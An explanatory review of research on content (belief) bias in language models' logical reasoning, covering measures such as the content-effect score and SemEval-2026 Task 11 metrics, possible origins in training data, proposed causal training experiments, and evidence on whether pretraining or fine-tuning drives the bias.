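# Changing training data and objectives to reduce content bias in language model reasoning

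## What is a content bias, and how is it measured?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and people use such models to write and check arguments. Checking an argument means asking whether its conclusion follows from its premises. Language models often also consider whether the conclusion is true, so they tend to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions and reject good arguments for unbelievable ones. This tendency is a content bias. Psychologists found it in people decades earlier and call it belief bias. The researchers who documented it in language models in 2022 proposed looking for its cause by changing how models are trained.

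*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates content bias with two short arguments. In the first, all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. In the second, all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. People often accept the first argument and are much less likely to accept the second, but both have the same invalid form. The premises establish only that all students and some essay-writers (or professors) read, and those two groups need not overlap. The readers who write essays could all have left university long ago. The arguments differ only in that students do write essays and are usually not professors.

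Neither argument is valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises by form alone, whether or not the statements are true. Plausibility is how well a statement, here the conclusion, agrees with what is true or believed about the world. It comes in degrees, but experimenters usually treat it as yes or no. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) count a conclusion as plausible if it is factually true, and they give an example of each combination of validity and plausibility.

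| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

A judge who called arguments valid when their conclusions were true and invalid when they were false would be right in the top left and bottom right cells and wrong in the other two. A content bias causes errors in those two cells, where a valid argument has a false conclusion or an invalid argument has a true one.

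### Three tasks

All four arguments in the table are syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion built from three terms, and each statement takes one of four forms: all A are B, no A are B, some A are B, or some A are not B. With four forms for each premise and four ways to arrange the terms, there are 64 types of premise pair. The classical rules also assume that the things named exist, and the top left argument would fail if there were no labradors.

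In the best-known human experiment on syllogisms, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people to judge validity and varied whether the conclusion was believable. As Lampinen and colleagues summarise the result, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. Later experiments repeated the finding, but psychologists still disagree about the nature of the bias. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that it is a response bias, meaning that belief changes how readily people answer "valid" but not how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The usual measure for language models, discussed below, detects one of these changes and largely misses the other.

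Natural language inference is an easier task. In its common form, a reader gets two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the standard examples, which do not always follow strict logic, so the 2022 study used a stricter version built on comparisons. One problem begins "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offers two endings: that seas are bigger than puddles, or that they are smaller. Only the second ending follows from the premise, even though the first is the true one.

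The Wason selection task is the hardest of the three. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break it. Most people pick the D, but they choose the 3 far more often than the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. In a 2004 experiment by Inglis and Simpson, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got such abstract versions right less than half the time. People do much better when a familiar social rule has the same structure. In one version, the cards represent drinkers and show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people then check the beer and the 16-year-old.

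The Wason task has no believable or unbelievable conclusion to judge. Researchers instead compare performance on realistic and arbitrary rules. A content effect on this task therefore means better performance on familiar material, which is a looser notion than being misled by a belief.

### The 2022 study and its results

Dasgupta, Lampinen and their colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, first posted their study online in 2022. They later added human participants, and *PNAS Nexus* published the expanded study in 2024. They wrote new problems for all three tasks because the classic ones might have been in a model's training text.

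Each logical structure appeared with several sets of content. For inference and syllogisms, a consistent version matched ordinary knowledge (ants are smaller than whales), a violating version reversed it (whales are smaller than ants), and a nonsense version replaced the nouns with invented words (kleegs are smaller than feps). The Wason rules were realistic, arbitrary or nonsense. One realistic rule required passengers leaving the US to have shown a passport, while an arbitrary one tied plural words to positive emotions. The nonsense Wason rules needed a different format, with cards carrying more or less of an invented attribute, so they isolate content less neatly than the nonsense syllogisms do.

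The human data came from UK residents recruited online in 2023, 625 in a first sample and 360 in a second. Each participant answered one question from each task and then rated how believable some of the statements were. The ratings confirmed that people found the consistent items more plausible. The researchers added the second sample because the first did so badly on the Wason task. They offered the second sample a 50p bonus for a correct answer on that task, but it made no significant difference.

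The models were Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 called Flan-PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Far stronger systems have since replaced them all, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the pattern across tasks has held up better.

On the inference task, people and models were mostly right whatever the content, and the researchers detected no significant effect of plausibility on accuracy in people or in any model. On syllogisms, people and all the models were significantly more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity. Most of this effect came from believable conclusions, which both people and models tended to call valid regardless of form. When conclusions were unbelievable, the answers of people and most models depended more on the logic. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 did not show this difference, and their answers depended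 more on content than on validity throughout. On nonsense syllogisms, answers generally leaned slightly towards "valid", but GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla accepted nearly everything.

The human participants as a whole did no better than chance on the Wason task. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance only on the realistic rules. Chinchilla, the larger PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did significantly better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, but the advantage was only marginally significant for the other two models. The models were generally more accurate than the people.

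On the easy inference task, the researchers measured confidence as well as accuracy, using the gap between the log-probabilities a model assigned to its first and second choices. When the correct ending contradicted common belief, the models still chose it but were less confident. They were also less confident on the problems that took people longer. Plausibility was therefore affecting the models' computation, but the problems were too easy for it to change their answers, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect.

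The way answers are scored can also hide a bias. For syllogisms and the Wason task, Lampinen and colleagues corrected each answer's probability for how likely the model was to produce those words anyway. Without this correction, several models called every syllogism valid. Such a strong preference for one answer can hide a content bias or be mistaken for one, so a good measure has to account for it. They left the correction out on the inference task because the answer there is itself a statement about the world, such as that seas are bigger than puddles, and correcting for its prior likelihood would have removed the effect they were studying.

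### The content effect as a number

Bertolazzi and colleagues supply a simple measure. They built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types, using ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines, and they sorted the items into the four cells of the table above. Write A for a model's accuracy in a cell, with v+ and v− for valid and invalid arguments and p+ and p− for plausible and implausible conclusions. Two gaps follow:

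Δ(v+) = A(v+, p+) − A(v+, p−)

Δ(v−) = A(v−, p−) − A(v−, p+)

The first is the advantage that a plausible conclusion gives on valid arguments. The second runs the other way round, because on invalid arguments it is the implausible conclusion that helps. The content effect, CE, is their mean:

CE = ½ [Δ(v+) + Δ(v−)]

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the model judges by plausibility alone, 0 means plausibility makes no net difference, and a negative score means the model favors implausible content.

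Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They tested it zero-shot, so it saw no solved examples, and it answered without first writing out its reasoning (doing so changes the results). It classified 100.00% of valid arguments correctly when the conclusion was plausible and 60.92% when it was implausible, a gap of 39.08 points. On invalid arguments it scored 98.04% with implausible conclusions and 67.50% with plausible ones, a gap of 30.54 points. The mean of the two gaps is 34.81 points, or a CE of 0.348.

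About 97% of the Qwen model's errors, with the four cells weighted equally, fall in the two cells where belief and form conflict. The overall accuracy of 81.62% doesn't show this, because random errors could produce the same figure. Participants in the 1983 experiment erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, whereas the model erred somewhat more often by rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

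The correct answer to a valid argument is "valid", and any other answer is correct for an invalid one. Substituting this into the two gaps shows that CE is the average rise in the rate of "valid" answers when the conclusion changes from implausible to plausible and the validity stays fixed. This is the shift in readiness that Dube, Rotello and Heit had in mind. If implausible conclusions instead lowered a model's accuracy by the same amount on valid and invalid arguments, one gap would be positive and the other equally negative, so CE would be zero.

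By the same algebra, a constant preference for one answer cancels out. A model that always answers "valid" has a CE of zero, as do a perfect reasoner and random guessing. CE therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

CE is hard to interpret when accuracy is high. If the four cells count equally and overall accuracy is A, CE cannot exceed 2(1 − A), because a model that makes few errors has few to distribute unevenly. At 95% accuracy, the ceiling is 0.10. An easier set of syllogisms or a more capable model will therefore lower CE even if plausibility influences the model as much as before, much as the easy inference problems did in the 2022 study. A fall from 0.35 to 0.05 may mean that content no longer affects the model's answers, or that the logic has become easy enough for the model to answer correctly most of the time despite that influence.

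### SemEval-2026 Task 11

The largest shared test of content bias so far came from SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in which research teams submit systems for language-processing problems set by organisers. Task 11 of the 2026 round asked for models that judge the validity of syllogisms regardless of plausibility. The training set was fairly small and in English only. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, count 960 items: 240 valid and believable, 240 valid and unbelievable, 234 invalid and believable, and 246 invalid and unbelievable. Teams could add their own data.

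The wording is more varied than in the textbook examples. In the organisers' sample item, the first premise is that not all canines are fish, the second is that no fish "belong to the class of mammals", and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because showing that some canines are not fish does not show that they are mammals.

The competition had four subtasks. The first asked systems to judge whether English arguments were valid. The second added irrelevant premises to the English arguments, and systems also had to identify the premises that the conclusion needed. The third and fourth repeated these two tasks in twelve languages, including Chinese, Swahili, Bengali, Telugu, English and several other European languages. Because the training data was only in English, the multilingual subtasks tested whether a system's handling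 of logical form transferred to languages for which it had no examples from the task.

SemEval's measure of bias uses the same four cells as CE but combines them differently. The organisers call one component the cross-plausibility effect. It is the average difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity. The other, the intra-plausibility effect, is the average difference between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, and the organisers include it to catch a preference for one answer. The total content effect is the mean of the two, on a scale of percentage points, and the organisers use it to discount accuracy in the ranking. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, write out the formula and show that every difference enters as an absolute value, so that gaps in opposite directions add up where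 in CE they would cancel. (They label the components differently, and their "intra" is the organisers' "cross".)

The easiest way to see how much this matters is to compare the Qwen model from the worked example with a baseline that Akinfaderin and Diallo tested, which fails in a different way. In the baseline, a language model only translates the syllogism into logical notation, and a theorem prover called Z3 decides whether it is valid. Z3 has no access to what the words mean. But when the translation goes wrong, a valid argument nearly always becomes invalid, so the baseline answers "invalid" far too often. The lower rows of the table are calculated from the accuracies in the upper rows.

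| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, zero-shot | Z3 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.00% | 50.5% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.92% | 53.9% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.50% | 98.0% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.04% | 97.2% |
| Cross-plausibility effect | 34.8 | 2.1 |
| Intra-plausibility effect | 34.8 | 45.4 |
| Total content effect | 34.8 | 23.8 |
| CE | 0.348 | −0.021 |

The two systems were tested on different syllogisms, so the comparison is about the measures, not about which system is better. Akinfaderin and Diallo report a total of 26.28 for the baseline, rather than the 23.8 here, because they average over five test splits, and absolute gaps are larger when computed separately for each split. Nearly all of the total comes from the baseline's tendency to answer "invalid", although either figure would suggest a strong content bias. Plausibility barely affects its answers, and the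 small effect it has runs opposite to belief bias.

In the Qwen column, the intra-plausibility effect is as large as the cross-plausibility effect, although the model has little overall preference for either answer. The model favours "valid" when the conclusion is plausible and "invalid" when it is not, and these two preferences don't cancel because the measure uses absolute values. So the intra-plausibility effect, which is meant to detect a preference for one answer, also responds to content bias, and readers can't tell from a high total alone what caused it. The four accuracies are more informative, and readers can compute either measure from them if a paper reports them.

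Absolute values have another consequence, which Kartáč and colleagues work out. Take a system with no content bias at all, equally accurate in all four cells. On a finite test its measured accuracies will still differ a little by luck, and since each difference counts as positive, the luck never averages out. With true accuracy a and N items per cell, the total content effect that one should expect from such a system is approximately

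200 √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The English test set had 191 items, or about 48 per cell. An unbiased system that is right 98% of the time should therefore score about 2.3 by chance, and one that is right 90% of the time nearly 5. Kartáč and colleagues compared the real entries for the first subtask with simulated unbiased systems and found only four with a content effect that chance could not readily explain. CE keeps its signs and would average zero for an unbiased system, but with 48 items per cell, a single test could easily give a result a few points above or below zero.

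At this level of accuracy, the answer key also matters. Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 errors their system made on 500 training items and found that in ten of them the system was right and the label was wrong. One argument labelled "invalid" had the premises that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal, and the conclusion that no bird can fly. Most of the other errors came from ambiguous wording. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that no flower is a plant or only that some flower is not, and whether the argument is valid depends on which meaning is used. The English test set seems to be free of clear labelling mistakes, but six of the system's ten errors there came from ambiguities of this kind.

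## What was proposed, and what would a causal manipulation show?

Lampinen and colleagues found that content bias can arise in a network that mostly learns to predict text, with no mechanism borrowed from human psychology, but they could not tell which aspects of the text were responsible. In discussing their results, they proposed that researchers "causally manipulate features of language model's training objective and experience", where experience means the training data, and see which features lead to the bias. The proposal is only a few sentences long and does not specify an experimental design. They expected such experiments to give clues to the origin of the same bias in people and to help developers choose training data.

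### Candidate explanations

Lampinen and colleagues offered two possible origins for content bias. First, people make belief-biased mistakes, and a model trained to predict their writing may learn those mistakes. Second, most text describes a believable world, so a model predicts text better if it assigns higher probability to believable statements, and this habit may carry over to judging arguments. A model could then become biased even if everyone who wrote its training text reasoned perfectly. People might acquire the bias in a similar way, because most situations they reason about are familiar and believable.

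Bertolazzi and colleagues later conjectured, more narrowly, that most valid arguments in text are also sound, meaning their premises are true. A valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion, so training text would seldom contain a valid argument with a false conclusion, and a model could learn to treat a true conclusion as a sign of validity. They offered no evidence for this and left it to future work.

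These explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if someone edited the training text and trained a new model on it.

| Edit to the training text | If models copy human errors | If plausibility helps prediction | If valid arguments are mostly sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the belief-biased judgements that people wrote | Bias falls | Little change | Little change |
| Make more of the ordinary text unbelievable, but leave the arguments alone | Little change | Bias falls | Little change |
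| Give more of the valid arguments false premises and conclusions | Little change while the human errors remain | Small fall | Bias falls |

More than one explanation may be right, so a researcher could combine the edits, for example by training models on four corpora. There would be one corpus for each combination of keeping or removing the human errors and making the valid arguments mostly sound or often unsound. The results would show how much each edit lowers the bias and whether both together lower it more than either alone.

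A small experiment on mathematical errors suggests that copying is at least possible. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on 5,000 problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected if it had only reproduced the training frequencies. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, models from 3.5 to 86 million parameters showed no preference for the correct solution. Belief bias is also a systematic error, so a model could plausibly absorb it from text. But Krestnikov also found a slight preference for the correct solution over a different false rule, and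 could not fully explain it.

Lampinen and colleagues also suggested a remedy, "targeted formal education". People with more formal education tend to reason more logically, although this may partly be because good reasoners stay in education longer. For a model, education would mean training with instructions to reason logically and to check and correct the results. Earlier work had found that pretraining on synthetic logic problems can improve reasoning. If such training reduced the bias, it would be useful to developers but would not show what caused the bias, because practice in logic could help against a bias of any origin.

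### Why comparing released models is not enough

Comparing existing models takes much less compute than training new ones, and Lampinen and colleagues made some of these comparisons. Chinchilla learned only to predict the next piece of text, the PaLM 2 models also learned to fill in gaps, and two of the five models had instruction tuning. All five showed broadly similar content effects, which suggested that the training objective matters little. But Chinchilla and PaLM 2 also differ in their training data, which could mask an effect of the objective.

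A larger comparison has the same weakness. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares 14 models and finds that better reasoners tended to show less belief bias, with a correlation of −0.565. Ability may reduce bias, or training on more logic and mathematics may both improve reasoning and reduce bias. Part of the correlation may also arise because highly accurate models make too few errors to show a large content effect. Outsiders often cannot examine the training data either. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese study of belief bias, tentatively attributes a pattern in the GPT models' results to the topics in their proprietary training data.

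A causal manipulation avoids these problems by changing one feature of training while keeping the architecture, the amount of data and the computing power the same. Deleting every belief-biased judgement would also shorten the corpus, and the missing text may affect the model for other reasons. Replacing each deleted passage with one of equal length on the same topic would be better. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) has an example of such matching. Its comparison models processed the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read) in the same number of training steps, with the same amount of computation, and differed only in the source of the data in an extra first stage.

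A narrow edit is also easier to interpret than a broad one. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, 2026) examined social stereotypes in 25 models whose developers had varied only the mixture of training text. Removing Reddit from one mixture brought gender bias closer to neutral on both of their tests, but racial bias rose on one test and fell on the other. Even a consistent effect would not have shown what about Reddit mattered, because it contributes opinions, topics and a style of writing.

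Automatic edits can make unintended changes, so researchers need to check the results. For *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025), a program rearranged words in English and Japanese text, and native speakers marked which words it should have swapped. The program's precision and recall were mostly near or above 80%. An edit meant to make arguments unsound would need a similar check, because it could also accidentally make a valid argument invalid.

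Training depends partly on chance because a random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs with different seeds at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was similar across most seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

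Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes in the ten largest of these models, each with 410 million parameters. On one test, the overall score varied by 3.94 percentage points between seeds, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. Some of this variation may come from the test, since van der Wal and colleagues suspected that small or poor sets of test items explained much of the variation in their gender-bias scores. Either way, a researcher who trained one model per corpus could easily mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the data. Each corpus therefore needs several seeds, and the difference between corpora has to be large relative to the differences between seeds.

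Reusing one seed for both corpora does not remove all the noise. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes that two runs with the same initial weights and data order can still diverge if the software groups the calculations differently.

Results also depend on when in training a model is tested. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), models were given obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then had to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pretraining, they switched back and forth between judging by what sounds true and by what is true. Two models compared at a single point in training might therefore differ only because one had just switched.

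### Two studies with controlled training data

Lampinen and colleagues cited two studies whose methods researchers could adapt to study content bias. In both, the experimenters generated the training sequences themselves and knew exactly how the datasets differed.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied why language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. They used images of handwritten characters, each labelled with a number. A training sequence showed eight labelled characters, followed by one whose label the model had to predict. In "bursty" sequences, that last character had already appeared three times, so the model could either find its label earlier in the sequence or recall it from earlier training.

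Both strategies gave the right answer during training, but only one could work on each type of test sequence. Some test sequences had new characters with random labels, so the model had to look back. Others had familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to remember their labels from training. Chan and colleagues varied the share of bursty sequences, the number of different characters and other features, using the same kind of transformer and running each condition three to five times. With more bursty sequences and more rare characters, models became better at looking back and worse at remembering. Recurrent networks, an older design, never learned to look back in the same setup.

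Content bias poses a similar problem. In ordinary text, judging an argument by its form may usually give the same answer as judging it by its plausibility, so the text alone does not determine which method a model learns.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, asked when intermediate steps help a model reach an answer. They generated data from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which directly influence others. In the main condition, each training sample showed a small cluster of neighbouring variables, so variables that strongly affect each other appeared together. One control took its clusters from the layout of a different network, and another showed nearly all the variables in every sample. The models had the same architecture and trained on about 922 million tokens each.

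The models were tested on inferring one variable from another when the two had never appeared together in training. Models trained on true neighbours did much better if they first generated values for intermediate variables. In the controls, generating these values brought no substantial benefit. The mismatched clusters are a particularly useful control because they show that clustering alone was not enough to produce the benefit.

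An experiment on content bias could apply this idea with two training corpora. One would contain many valid arguments with false conclusions. The control corpus would contain just as many false statements, but place them elsewhere, so that its valid arguments remained mostly sound. If only the first corpus reduced the bias, exposure to false statements alone could not explain the reduction.

### A worked example

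A small calculation shows how the conjecture about sound arguments could produce a bias. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model has two cues to an argument's validity: its form, which the model reads imperfectly, and the plausibility of its conclusion. Suppose also that the cues are independent given validity, so that among valid arguments the form cue carries no information about plausibility, and likewise among invalid ones. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, then gives

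ln [P(valid | both cues) / P(invalid | both cues)] =
ln [P(valid) / P(invalid)] + ln [P(form | valid) / P(form | invalid)] + ln [P(plausibility | valid) / P(plausibility | invalid)]

The left side is the log-odds of "valid", which is positive when "valid" is the more likely answer. The right side is the sum of a prior, which reflects how common valid arguments are, and a term for each cue.

Suppose 90% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid arguments in the training text have plausible conclusions. A plausible conclusion then adds ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to the log-odds that an argument is valid, and an implausible one adds ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Suppose also that valid and invalid arguments are equally common, so the prior log-odds are zero. If a valid argument has an implausible conclusion and a weak form cue, only three times as common among valid arguments as among invalid ones, the cue adds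 ln 3 = 1.10. The total is −0.51, and the model wrongly rejects the argument. If the cue is instead 100 times as common among valid arguments, it adds ln 100 = 4.61, which brings the total to 3.00, and the model accepts the argument.

If equal shares of valid and invalid arguments have plausible conclusions, the plausibility term is ln 1 = 0. The table converts the log-odds for a valid argument into the probability that the model assigns to "valid".

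| Training data | Form cue | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed (90% and 50%) | Weak | 84% | 38% |
| Skewed (90% and 50%) | Strong | 99% | 95% |
| Balanced | Weak | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced | Strong | 99% | 99% |

On the skewed data, a stronger form cue shrinks the gap between plausible and implausible conclusions from 47 points to 4. The plausibility term is exactly as large as before, but the stronger form cue outweighs it, so an accuracy test might well miss the bias. The 47-point gap returns when an argument's form is harder to read. Training on balanced data removes the influence of plausibility, so there is no gap even when the form cue is weak.

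The calculation also shows a gap in the conjecture. Text could produce this bias only if plausible conclusions were more common among valid arguments than among invalid ones. If 90% of the invalid arguments in text also had plausible conclusions, plausibility would carry no information about validity, even if the model rarely saw valid but unsound arguments. Testing the conjecture on real text would require counting how often valid and invalid arguments each have plausible conclusions.

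Some datasets let a model guess the answer from the conclusion alone. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small model learned to classify inference problems from a widely used dataset without seeing the premises. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, though it may have relied on patterns in the wording as well as plausibility. The SemEval training set is much better balanced. The plausibility term calculated from its four counts is less than 0.03 in either direction.

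### How well the example fits the observed errors

With a prior of zero and weak form cues, the only error in the example is rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions. A plausible conclusion adds only 0.59, which doesn't offset the 1.10 that an invalid form subtracts. Qwen3-14B, which Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested without written reasoning, roughly fit this pattern. It was right on only 60.92% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but on 90.83% of invalid arguments with plausible ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fits less well because it made both kinds of error at fairly similar rates.

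People and most of the 2022 models mainly made the opposite error, accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The example can produce this pattern if the prior favours "valid". Prior odds of 2 to 1 add 0.69 to the log odds, enough for the model to accept both the valid argument with an implausible conclusion and the invalid one with a plausible conclusion. Such a prior is reasonable if writers mostly make valid arguments. The lean towards "valid" on nonsense syllogisms also suggests a prior of this kind.

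The example's assumption that the cues simply add up fits the data worst. If they did, form would count equally whether or not the conclusion was believable. Among the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested, this held only for Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2, and it did not hold for people. For the rest, form counted for more when the conclusion was unbelievable. A strong tendency to answer "valid" could make this difference appear in percentages, because most believable arguments would already be accepted almost every time. But Chinchilla had that tendency on nonsense syllogisms and did not show the difference.

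The Qwen3-14B results are uneven as well. If we treat its acceptance rates as probabilities, a plausible conclusion raises the log-odds of "valid" by about 3.2 for valid arguments and 1.2 for invalid ones. In the example, the increase is 2.2 for both. Some of those rates depend on only two or three unusual answers, so the difference may be due to chance. But plausibility may also affect how carefully a reader or a model checks the argument's form, which a sum of independent cues doesn't account for.

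### Has anyone run the experiment?

A direct test would train models from scratch on corpora that differ only in how often valid arguments are also true. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, although one may have appeared elsewhere. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) uses materials close to those such a test would need, including controlled sets of syllogisms and nonsense words, but it studies fine-tuning of a pretrained model, which would bring any existing bias with it.

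*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) comes closer in design. It tested whether models do better at causal reasoning when trained on more data from interventions, in which someone sets a variable rather than just observing it. The share of such data rose from none to all in six steps. Accuracy fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and then 0.2, then rose to 0.4 and stayed there, so more interventional data did not steadily improve it. A sensible idea about training data can fail when tested, and comparing only two corpora would have shown much less.

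In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B solved more mathematics problems when its answer opened with "Okay", a word that began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of its training. They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage's data and retrained the model from the same starting point, with the same recipe, data order and seed. When the researchers made answers open with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data.

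Answers that opened with "Okay" still reached 38.3% accuracy, although the word no longer appeared in this stage of training. The model had probably learned the association earlier. Accuracy with "Okay" fell to 0.2% only when Wang and colleagues also edited the data so that the word introduced questions.

If a model has already learned that valid arguments tend to have true conclusions, this content bias may persist even after valid arguments with true conclusions are removed from later training. The model may need to see many valid arguments with false conclusions before the bias weakens. Training from scratch avoids this problem but requires far more compute.

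## Does the bias come from pretraining or from fine-tuning?

Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of requests, answers and human preferences. If fine-tuning creates content bias, they may be able to remove it by changing a few hundred thousand examples. If pretraining creates it, they would have to change the pretraining text or find fine-tuning data strong enough to undo what the model has learned.

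Pretraining alone can produce the bias, since Chinchilla and both sizes of PaLM 2 showed it without instruction tuning. The evidence about what fine-tuning adds is less consistent.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Lampinen and colleagues made one close comparison, between the larger PaLM 2 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM 2, and the two performed similarly. Across all their models and tasks, they found no consistent difference in accuracy or content effects between base and tuned models, although the tuned models distributed probability over the answers differently.

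Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that tuning increased the bias. They compared GPT-3, T5 and Mistral with tuned versions of each, using syllogisms based on those from the 2022 study. Their two scores compare arguments about real things with arguments made of invented words. Writing n for the invented words and keeping the earlier notation for accuracy, the scores are

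belief-valid = A(v+, p+) − A(v+, n)

belief-invalid = A(v−, p−) − A(v−, n)

A positive score means that the model does better when belief supports the right answer than when it has no relevant beliefs.

| Base model and tuned version | Belief-valid, before and after | Belief-invalid, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 | 0.00, 0.21 | 0.04, 0.65 |
| T5-11B and Flan-T5 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.39 |
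| Mistral-7B and Mistral-Instruct | 0.01, 0.26 | 0.05, 0.31 |

The base models' near-zero scores are hard to reconcile with the bias in Chinchilla and PaLM 2. This may be partly because a model can't show a bias on a task until it can do the task. As with CE, a model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores zero. The base T5 gets 23.0% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing would give 25%. Such models may have learned to answer the question at all only through tuning, so their bias could not show before then. Consistent with this, accuracy and bias rose together in the GPT-3 family. However, the base models' scores mostly stayed low even when the models were shown a few examples of the answer format.

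Itzhak and colleagues also scored base models by the likelihood of each possible answer, but tuned models by the text they generated. A small check using likelihoods for the tuned models gave similar results, so this difference in scoring probably matters less.

A bigger problem is that neither score includes the cases where belief and logic conflict, which are valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones. The larger of two Flan-T5 models accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than the smaller one, which is a stronger bias, yet its belief-invalid score was lower. Both scores also depend heavily on how the model handles invented words. Chinchilla accepted nearly every nonsense syllogism in the 2022 study, so its belief-valid score could hardly have been positive, however biased the model was.

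### Cross-tuning

The 2023 comparison left open whether tuning creates a bias or brings out one that the base model already has. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the two. They drew a causal graph with three possible causes of bias: pretraining, the instruction data and chance events during fine-tuning. The graph separates latent bias, meaning patterns inside the model, from the bias observed in its answers. They assumed that pretraining mainly shapes the latent bias and that chance affects only the observed bias. They inferred the latent bias from what stayed the same when they changed the fine-tuning, rather than measuring it directly.

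The main experiment used OLMo-7B and T5-11B because their training data was public and their biases were clearly different. The original developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. During this tuning, T5's belief-valid score rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32.

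They first repeated each model's own fine-tuning with three random seeds. Individual scores could change a lot between runs. For example, OLMo's score for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averages over the seeds were more stable, and their correlation with the original tuned models' scores was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. For about two-thirds of the biases, the repeated runs matched the original in direction or came close enough that the difference could be noise.

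They then swapped the instruction datasets, which they call cross-tuning, by tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. Models tuned on the same data should resemble each other if instruction data determines a bias, while swapping the data should change little if the base model determines it. The appendix gives the belief-valid scores.

| Base model | Original tuning | Tulu-2, mean (three seeds) | Flan, mean (three seeds) |
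|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.32 (Tulu-2) | −0.20 (−0.14, −0.26, −0.20) | −0.23 (−0.31, −0.31, −0.06) |
| T5-11B | 0.50 (Flan) | 0.08 (0.09, 0.10, 0.06) | 0.10 (0.09, 0.11, 0.11) |

The swap made almost no difference to either mean, and all twelve runs kept the sign of their base model's original tuned version.

To look at all the biases together, Itzhak and colleagues represented each model as a list of 32 scores and tested whether the lists grouped better by base model or by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, better separated groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping.

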